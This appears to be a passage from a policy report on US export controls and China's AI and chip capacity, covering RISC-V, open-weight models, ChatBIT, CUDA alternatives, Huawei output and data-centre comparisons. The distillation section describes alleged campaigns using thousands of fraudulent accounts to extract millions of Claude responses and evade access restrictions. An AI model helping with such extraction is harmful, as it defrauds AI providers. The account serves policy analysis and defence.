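In a letter to the commerce secretary on 1 November, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) called for Americans to be required to obtain a licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V or any other instruction set. They argued that China was using RISC-V to escape export controls and that American engineers were helping it do so. They wrote that China had accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, both on the Entity List, had joined a new Chinese committee on RISC-V standards.

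Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, took a narrower approach in September 2025. He asked BIS to consider its powers over "deemed" exports where American companies contribute to projects that give listed Chinese companies a role in governance (Warner, 2025). He accepted that most open-source work lies outside the EAR. According to *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), he was concerned about membership organisations that are open in name but work more like cartels.

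Warner was right that Huawei and Phytium sit on the board. He also wrote that Chinese firms held nearly half of its seats, but they held 6 of 22 in November 2026. The board may have changed in the meantime, or he may have meant the premier tier.

The best argument for restriction is that engineers from Huawei can learn things from working with engineers from Google and Nvidia that aren't in a manual, such as why other options were rejected and which designs proved slow in practice. Chinese participants also help shape the standard. According to 快科技, the board approved a memory-protection extension on 31 August 2026, and a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had led its development.

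### The case against

CSET calls attempts to control RISC-V "legally tenuous and potentially counterproductive". BIS can't restrict what a Swiss association publishes or whom it admits. CSET finds only one clear option, restricting the participation of US persons.

Even that option has legal limits. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate Americans' activities only when they relate to certain subjects, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military or intelligence services. In October 2022 BIS relied on the risk of weapons of mass destruction to stop Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants. Linking a committee that defines instructions for general-purpose processors to a weapon would be much harder.

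Warner's proposal has a different weakness. Deemed-export rules apply only to technology subject to the EAR, which excludes anything engineers post publicly. BIS also lets companies share some technology with listed organisations to develop standards. It introduced that exception after the 2019 Huawei listing drove American companies out of telecoms standards bodies, leaving Chinese members with more influence.

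The same could happen at RISC-V International. If the nine or so American directors left and nobody replaced them, Chinese organisations would hold 6 of the remaining 13 seats, or 46 percent. A rule meant to reduce Chinese influence would then have raised the Chinese share of seats to the "nearly half" that Warner complained about.

RISC-V International's chief executive at the time, Callista Redmond, told the lawmakers that people worldwide had contributed to the standard and that no single company or country controlled it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*. In bunniestudios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, Andrew Huang, an American engineer who sells devices with RISC-V processors, compares an instruction set to a dictionary, which people can use to write secret documents as well as public ones. American companies can likewise keep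 their RISC-V designs secret, and export law can then control those designs. He warns that even narrow restrictions could force American technology companies with any exposure to the Chinese market to pay royalties to Arm, which isn't American.

Some companies already sell proprietary RISC-V designs to China. Pan reports in *Amid intensifying tech war, 1 US chip design firm sees opportunity* that SiFive, an American company founded by RISC-V's inventors, is allowed to export its cores to Chinese customers that aren't on the Entity List. If Washington thinks American expertise is the problem, it could lower the performance limits on such designs, which would be much easier to enforce than a rule about standards meetings.

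The opponents have the better case. China already has the specification and many engineers who know it well, so Washington could withhold only future contributions. These have some value, since Google, Intel, Nvidia and others jointly pay for work on RISC-V versions of Linux, compilers and AI software. But they publish the results, so Chinese companies would lose access only if the work stopped, and then American RISC-V companies would lose it too.

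### The Commerce Department's review

In April 2024 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks of China's work on RISC-V (Nellis, Reuters, *US is reviewing risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology*). It was considering what it could do within its powers, but wanted to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups.

It has apparently never published a conclusion. Warner's letter came 17 months later and did not mention the review. BIS did not mention instruction sets in its summary of the November 2026 rule. American and Chinese companies still work together on the standard. In July 2026 Qi Xiaoning, an Alibaba vice-president, described such collaboration as "already the reality" (Shen, 2026, *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research*).

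### A server processor from a free specification

Suppose that a research institute in Beijing, which is not on the Entity List, downloads the RISC-V manual and wants a 64-core server processor. It still needs nearly everything:

| Need | Possible sources | US control |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | XiangShan, Alibaba, SiFive | None on XiangShan or Alibaba's cores; SiFive's need a licence above the floating-point limit |
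| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA; Chinese or open-source tools | Licence for American tools if the seller knows that the chip is advanced and that a Chinese plant will make it |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | In practice a licence for TSMC and Samsung at 16/14 nanometres or finer; SMIC depends on controlled machines |
| Memory | Ordinary server memory, including Chinese brands | None, unless the chip uses HBM |
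| Operating system and compilers | Linux and other open-source programs | None |

XiangShan supplies a processor core. For a complete server chip, the institute also needs circuits that connect the cores to one another, to memory and to the network. Synopsys, Cadence and other companies sell these circuits ready-made, and Chinese suppliers offer some of their own.

Access to a foundry is the hardest requirement to meet. When the C950 was launched, TSMC or Samsung could still supply a chip to an unlisted Chinese customer without a licence if the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and no Chinese company packaged it. Alibaba's 128-core, Arm-based Yitian 710 has 60 billion transistors, so a 64-core chip might have come close to the limit. 钟 reports that the C950 is based on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The November 2026 rule then closed this licence-free route to Chinese designers.

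The institute could have SMIC make the chip, but it would have to compete with Huawei for capacity on SMIC's best lines, and the chip would be slower or use more power. It could also use an older process such as TSMC's 28-nanometre one, which the foundry rule doesn't cover, but the processor would be much slower.

The institute would lose the American tools and SiFive's cores if BIS listed it, but it would still have the manual, XiangShan and Linux. RISC-V therefore protects the institute only against Arm or Intel withdrawing a licence, and does not ease the shortage of advanced manufacturing.

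### Why RISC-V matters less for AI chips

An AI chip gets most of its speed from large circuits that multiply matrices and from fast memory beside them. Nvidia, AMD and most of their competitors control these circuits with their own instruction sets, so a ban on RISC-V would take nothing essential from Huawei's Ascend chips.

Asanović writes in RISC-V International's annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. That may well be true, but the RISC-V cores often do only supporting work. Nvidia shipped a billion of them in 2024 for jobs such as managing power and security inside its graphics chips. In the American company Tenstorrent's Blackhole chip, which Nassyr and colleagues tested, the SiFive cores also support a larger array of AI cores.

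A RISC-V server processor can run an AI model by itself, but slowly. In August 2026 Alibaba showed the C950 running a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen model at 30 tokens per second. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so reading it once per token requires about 405 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H20 can read its memory ten times as fast and serve many more users at once. The C950 could run a private assistant on a company's own server, but it won't replace a cluster of AI chips.

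A standard set of matrix instructions would make RISC-V more important. Many RISC-V companies have added their own, so programmers have to adapt their software to each chip. RISC-V International is considering three approaches. The most ambitious gives matrices their own storage and can work without the vector extension, which makes it attractive for cheap AI chips. David Chen, a director from the Chinese AI chip company Stream Computing, helped start the group working on it. If Chinese chipmakers adopted one standard, they could share the cost of software and together offer an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. That would weaken the argument that selling Nvidia chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

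RISC-V would also matter more if BIS's performance limits began to cover ordinary processors, as CSET expects. Some server processors may already be close. Intel's recent server cores can perform 2,048 eight-bit operations per clock cycle. A processor with 64 such cores at 3.2 gigahertz would have a TPP of about 3,360, which is enough for at least the lower tier of 3A090 unless its silicon covers more than 2,100 square millimetres. If BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying such processors from Intel or AMD, they would need Chinese ones. RISC-V would let any Chinese designer try to supply them without Arm's or Intel's permission, if it could find a foundry to make them.

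## Open AI models and open-source software

The exclusion that covers the RISC-V manual also covers published software and published AI models. Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights. A laboratory in Beijing can do so without anyone needing a licence. The exclusion matters because BIS has long counted offering software for download abroad as an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes.

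The export-control exclusion for published models covers the files, but not everything Americans might do with them. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military intelligence unit adapt a public model could still break the law, because BIS separately restricts that kind of support.

### The encryption cases

BIS could narrow its own definition of "published", but the US Constitution might prevent it from controlling material that the new definition excludes. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when exporters needed a licence even to post strong encryption software online.

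Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that code is speech and that the licence was a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking), which American courts rarely allow. He won in the district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. But the Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The best-known ruling in favour of publishing code is therefore not a binding precedent.

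Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a narrower ruling that still stands. Officials had let him export a printed textbook chapter on encryption but required a licence for encryption programs in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the rules, and said that courts must also consider what code does. The government can therefore restrict code for its function if it shows a real harm and restricts no more speech than necessary.

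Model weights are a harder case than source code because they are billions of numbers produced by a training run, and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. A court might therefore give them less protection than Snuffle, particularly if the government could show that a model helped people make weapons. But researchers do study and modify published weights, and a worldwide licence requirement for publishing them would closely resemble the one Bernstein fought. No appeals court seems to have decided the question, so BIS would take a considerable legal risk by imposing one.

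### The control on model weights

BIS avoided that risk when it wrote 4E091, its only control-list entry for weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Exporting the weights would have required a licence for every destination. The rule made an exception for companies from the United States and 18 close allies if they stored the weights securely, and set a presumption of denial for customers headquartered elsewhere.

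A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on restricted chips. BIS also told American cloud companies to be suspicious if the American subsidiary of a company from outside the allied group rented computing power to train a model of that size, because the subsidiary might export the weights.

The control exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open one, because there is little point in keeping a model from China when a better one is freely available. Anyone, including a Chinese company, could therefore release weaker closed American models from the control by publishing a strong enough open model. A laboratory could also have needed a licence to send a closed model to one bank in Switzerland, even though it could have published the same model to the whole world without one.

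Exporters never had to comply, and the rule of November 2026 removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster reports.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two closed models by telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and switched both models off worldwide. Access returned on 1 July. Customers had been using the models on Anthropic's servers without downloading anything, and BIS had concluded in its opinions on remote software that this kind of use was not an export. A developer cannot switch off an open model in this way once its weights are public. Khawam concludes that export controls can still help, but only at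 the right chokepoints.

### ChatBIT and its successors

The best-documented case of the Chinese military using an open American model became public in autumn 2024, through research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, and a Reuters report of 1 November. A paper from that June described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Six Chinese researchers from three institutions wrote the paper. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body.

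Chinese researchers built ChatBIT by training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta published in 2023, on military dialogues. They wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. According to Reuters, ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The comparison must have been narrow. On a standard test of general knowledge, Meta reports scores of 55 percent for the original 13-billion-parameter model and 86 percent for GPT-4, and a little extra training would not close that gap.

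Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which forbade military applications. It also called a single, outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" next to China's spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's AI research, said the researchers had used only about 100,000 dialogues, a tiny amount of data for a language model. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

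Meta was probably right that ChatBIT was a weak product, but the small dataset shows how little a user needs once the weights are public. If each dialogue had 200 tokens, training on the full set three times would take about an hour on one server with eight A100s. Chip controls can't prevent work on that scale, and Meta couldn't enforce its policy against a Chinese military laboratory.

Other Chinese papers from the same period describe work with Llama on electronic warfare and policing. In June 2025 the American security company Recorded Future reported that the Chinese military had adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. By then DeepSeek was becoming the usual choice. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 article and found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned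 Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they estimated would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built, and tenders show only what units wanted to buy, not what they use. Still, the records suggest that Chinese military users now have little need for Llama.

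### Leaving CUDA with open-source tools

Open software also makes it easier to replace Nvidia's chips. Programmers used to write much of their AI code directly for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Most now use PyTorch, a free framework created by Meta's engineers, which lets them call for an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, without specifying how the chip should do it. PyTorch then runs the code that the chip's maker has supplied for that operation. Huawei supplies such code for its Ascend chips, so in simple cases a developer can switch to them by changing little more than the name of the device.

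| Task | Usual software on Nvidia chips | Equivalent on Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Describing and training a model | PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's plug-in, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Writing fast routines (kernels) | CUDA C++ or Triton | Ascend C or Huawei's version of Triton |
| Ready-made mathematics | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Libraries in Huawei's CANN platform |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
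| Serving a model to users | vLLM | vLLM with an Ascend plug-in |

The maker of a new chip still has to supply a lot of code, but less than before. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators, and since 2023 its compiler has been able to reduce them to about 250 basic ones.

Developers can use Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, to write their own routines. The programmer uses a language close to Python to describe what should happen to a block of data, and the compiler divides the work among the chip's circuits and schedules when to fetch data from memory. OpenAI said that matrix multiplication code as fast as Nvidia's own took under 25 lines. The same code can run on another company's chip if someone has written a compiler for that chip.

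vLLM began at Berkeley in 2023 as a program for running finished models. It shares out a chip's memory among many simultaneous conversations and gives applications a standard way to send requests. A company that already uses vLLM can move its chatbot to Ascend servers without changing the applications that rely on it.

Performance still ties developers to CUDA. A Triton routine tuned for an H100 may run slowly on an Ascend chip, because Huawei divides matrix and vector work between separate circuits and arranges memory differently. New techniques also tend to appear on Nvidia's chips first. FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, came out in 2022 as CUDA code, and a later version relies on features specific to the H100. Nvidia has had since 2007 to find faults in its libraries, and its users can search years of error reports from other developers.

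The difficulty is greatest in training. A run may keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a fault in one chip or one communication routine can stop them all or spoil the result undetected. Running a finished model for users is easier, because a failed server affects only a few users and engineers need to optimise only the operations that model uses. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips delayed its V4 model, but that the company uses Huawei's chips to run the finished model.

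American companies pay for much of this software, partly because they want to depend less on Nvidia themselves. Senator Mark Warner called that ironic in his 2025 letter, writing that the companies had "catalyzed the conditions for PRC breakthroughs". His office said he was also concerned about Chinese companies' role in the PyTorch Foundation, which runs the project, and in the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which develops networking standards. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation as a top-tier member in 2023. Expelling Huawei would not end its access to PyTorch, because the code is public and Huawei maintains its own plug-in.

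### Chinese models abroad

In 2023 Chinese developers often built on American open models. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its first model. By October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, was saying that his company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. In early December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model and Amazon's Ergo was the best American one, according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

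Usage figures also support this, but they have limits. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that Chinese models had led American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Four of the five most used models were Chinese. Requests sent straight to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic don't pass through OpenRouter, so its figures don't measure shares of the world market. Use of the top model, a preview of a Tencent model, had grown by 379 percent in a week, which looks more like the result of a promotion or a few very large users than settled demand.

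This weakens the case for restricting American open models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting them down would probably not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models. The argument is convincing as long as Chinese laboratories already have open models at least as good. It would be less convincing if an American company were about to publish a model far better than theirs, since they would then get the model without needing the large amount of computing power used to train it.

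On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

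AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's draft export controls would cover installing a model on computers abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not letting foreigners use the model over the internet. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so the controls would not apply to Kimi and Qwen models that people have already downloaded.

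Under the Chinese draft, open-source exports of restricted technology would go through a simplified licensing procedure, which might apply to future model releases. Unlike the American rules, the draft seems to give the government a say before publication. Beijing could use that to hold back a model it considered too valuable, though if it did so often, Chinese companies would lose the foreign users they have gained through open releases.

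### Distillation

Anyone can copy published weights. A closed model's weights stay on its owner's servers, but a competitor can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The competitor collects many questions and answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way, or uses the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones.

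A fairly small collection of one model's answers can make another, already competent model much more capable. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it published R1 along with smaller Qwen and Llama models that its researchers had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 64 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini.

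That same month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In material published with its *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many texts that OpenAI's models had written.

The accusations became much more specific in 2026. In February OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. That month Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro,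 2026) puts the number of extracted responses at 28 million.

| Accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | a fifth |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 16 times |
| Alibaba | 28 million | 35 times |

In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, said that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency that named those four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI. It called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's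 famous $5.6 million cost figure excluded the cost of data it had obtained this way. On Beijing's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said distillation is a common, neutral technique, that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. None of this answers the charge about fraudulent accounts. Independent researchers raised a better objection to Kratsios's claim. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence for it and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.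 Anthropic says it used technical data about the requests to trace the February campaigns, and that it traced some of the traffic to particular staff, but outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in how people explain those companies' progress.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because Chinese progress partly reflects American models and because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. The second point is doubtful for the simplest kind of distillation. If Alibaba's 28 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 28 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have processed that in about two and a half hours. Reinforcement learning takes far more computing, because the weaker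 model must make many attempts of its own. Distillation also works well only on a model that is already good, which somebody must first train on many chips. Distillation therefore helps a follower make better use of scarce chips but doesn't replace them.

Most distillation of this kind does not evade export controls, because under BIS's traditional view, sending questions to an American server does not involve an export. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries from using Claude. Violating those terms is a breach of contract, and opening accounts under false names may also be fraud. If the US government again treated access to a hosted model as an export, as it did for less than three weeks in June 2026, the same conduct could break export law.

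The laboratories are responding by improving their detection of distillation and sharing warnings with one another. In April 2026 the White House promised them intelligence and help with defences, in a memo described by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers and never find out.

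Some officials also wanted to retaliate with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Industry has campaigned against this. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be "a terrible idea", but argues that open models should face the same requirements to reduce risks as closed ones. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access to the Chinese models, according to Chen and Li.

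A ban would also face a legal obstacle similar to the one in the encryption cases. The emergency powers law that the US government uses against foreign technology exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has ruled on whether the exemption covers model weights. Even if a ban survived in court, the government could realistically enforce it only against cloud companies that host Chinese models, not against everyone who has already downloaded one.

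## What the controls have done to Chinese computing capacity

Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open models in the world, four years after Washington began restricting the chips they train on. Nobody can observe how the laboratories would have done without the restrictions, so their success doesn't show that the restrictions had no effect. Comparing China before and after October 2022 can't isolate that effect either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the first broad controls, and the boom that followed changed the demand for chips everywhere.

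### Comparisons that come close

The effect of a single rule is easier to judge over a short period. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia's H20 sales in China fell from billions of dollars a quarter to zero after the licence requirement of April 2025. Beijing had not yet begun to discourage purchases, so the rule almost certainly caused the drop. But Nvidia's accounts can't show what the customers did instead, and some of them rented chips abroad.

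Another approach is to compare a company that lost access to TSMC with one that kept it. Huawei lost access and fell back from 5-nanometre phone chips to 7-nanometre ones. Xiaomi, which had much less experience of designing chips, launched a 3-nanometre phone chip made by TSMC in 2025. With the same access, Huawei would very probably have had one too. The comparison covers only one company on each side, and phone chips rather than AI chips, but it's hard to think of another explanation for the gap.

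Chinese developers also say that they are short of chips. David Feith, a former US official, told Congress that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly described limited access to chips. Such statements can be excuses for weak results, so those that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned, and its president blamed the supply of AI chips. According to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, but Huawei has an interest in that claim because it sells alternatives to American chips.

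Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing capacity at Chinese laboratories partly to limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. Even without the controls, American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese ones. Tencent's case suggests that the controls mattered more than money for the largest Chinese companies, but a start-up could easily be limited by both.

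### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025. SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Both figures are about four times the maximum that Kessler gave Congress. Kessler's figure may have left out chips with dies from TSMC.

For 2026 Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million processors. It worked this out from the memory that Huawei could get:

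| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the year's Ascend chips need foreign memory, and only one in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The exact mix is uncertain. The smuggling figures, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, rest on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

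The 950 is a respectable chip compared with what China can buy. Its TPP is about 8,000, half the H100's but more than three times the H20's. The 950DT also matches the H20's memory speed of 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR's memory speed is only 1.6 terabytes per second, so Huawei intends it for reading a user's prompt, which needs more calculation and less memory traffic.

Yield limits what Huawei can design. Each of the 950's two dies measures about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for the 910C's dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the smaller size raises the share of good dies from 26 to 45 percent. Huawei probably shrank the die for that reason, since it now depends on SMIC. SMIC is also slow, which ties up more wafers and delays every correction. According to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC takes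 around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

Even so, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the tighter limit now. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and Ascend production to need at most 20,000 of them. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output, measured in computing power, could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

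Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, and Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028. But SMIC can't print denser circuits without better lithography, so Nvidia's chips will pull further ahead. Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically in phones from 2026 and in AI chips from 2030. The export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires, at least for two layers.

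This adds up to about 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives 4 percent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, has a lower estimate, cited by Feith, of 62,000 to 160,000 equivalents of Nvidia's newer B300. Epoch AI's total would be about 350,000 on that scale, between two and six times as high. The difference matters to anyone planning a Chinese data centre, but it is very small next to the American total of nearly 7 million.

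If all the chips that BIS licensed for China in the six months to May 2026 had been H200s, they would have equalled Huawei's output for the year.

### DeepSeek's live service on Ascend chips

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). This is some evidence that the chips can be used for demanding work, which production figures don't show.

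凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's operating figures for the 950DT. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The service was fast. Half of all users received the first token of the answer within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens per second for each of them.

The figures are less startling given that DeepSeek had already processed 97.2 percent of the input in earlier requests and stored the results, leaving the chips only about 2,800 new tokens to process per request. At full load, each chip took in 930,000 tokens per second including the stored part, or 26,000 without it. The result still counts as a success for Huawei, because reusing stored results is also normal on Nvidia's chips and doesn't account for the speed at which the model writes.

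Training on Chinese chips is less well established. DeepSeek tried it and failed despite help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as an open question. If the claim is true, DeepSeek was stopped by problems of software and experience, and other laboratories will overcome them too.

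### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI servers. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before that building opened.

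The resulting estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even at the top of it Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much.

Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger, so Horinger is a fair choice for the comparison. But comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap if Chinese companies spread their chips across more sites.

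National totals are much harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity, which should be easier to count, differ by a factor of 15.

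Their own building-by-building count of data-centre power, for servers of all kinds, is 24 gigawatts for China and 56 for the United States. So the United States has a bit more than twice as much data-centre power but perhaps seven times as much AI computing. China evidently has buildings and electricity but lacks good chips to put in them, as one would expect if the controls were working, though a shortage of money for chips would look similar.

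Estimates of the gap also differ because some count only a year's new chips and others count everything installed. The Institute for Progress calculated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing as China in 2026. That is compatible with the United States having seven times as much in total, because China still has chips it bought, rented or smuggled in earlier years.

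### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two American policies and compared the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese companies in 2030. Under the "transactional" policy, Washington lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips abroad, but only from the big American cloud companies. Under the other policy, it enforces the limits on renting, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium modelled each policy with both slow and fast growth in China's own chip production.

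| American policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium says that enforcement would widen the gap between American and Chinese computing capacity in 2027 from six times to twelve. If the American total is about the same in both cases, enforcement would halve China's. Without enforcement, then, roughly half the computing available to Chinese companies that year would come through renting, smuggling and licensed sales, the channels that enforcement would close.

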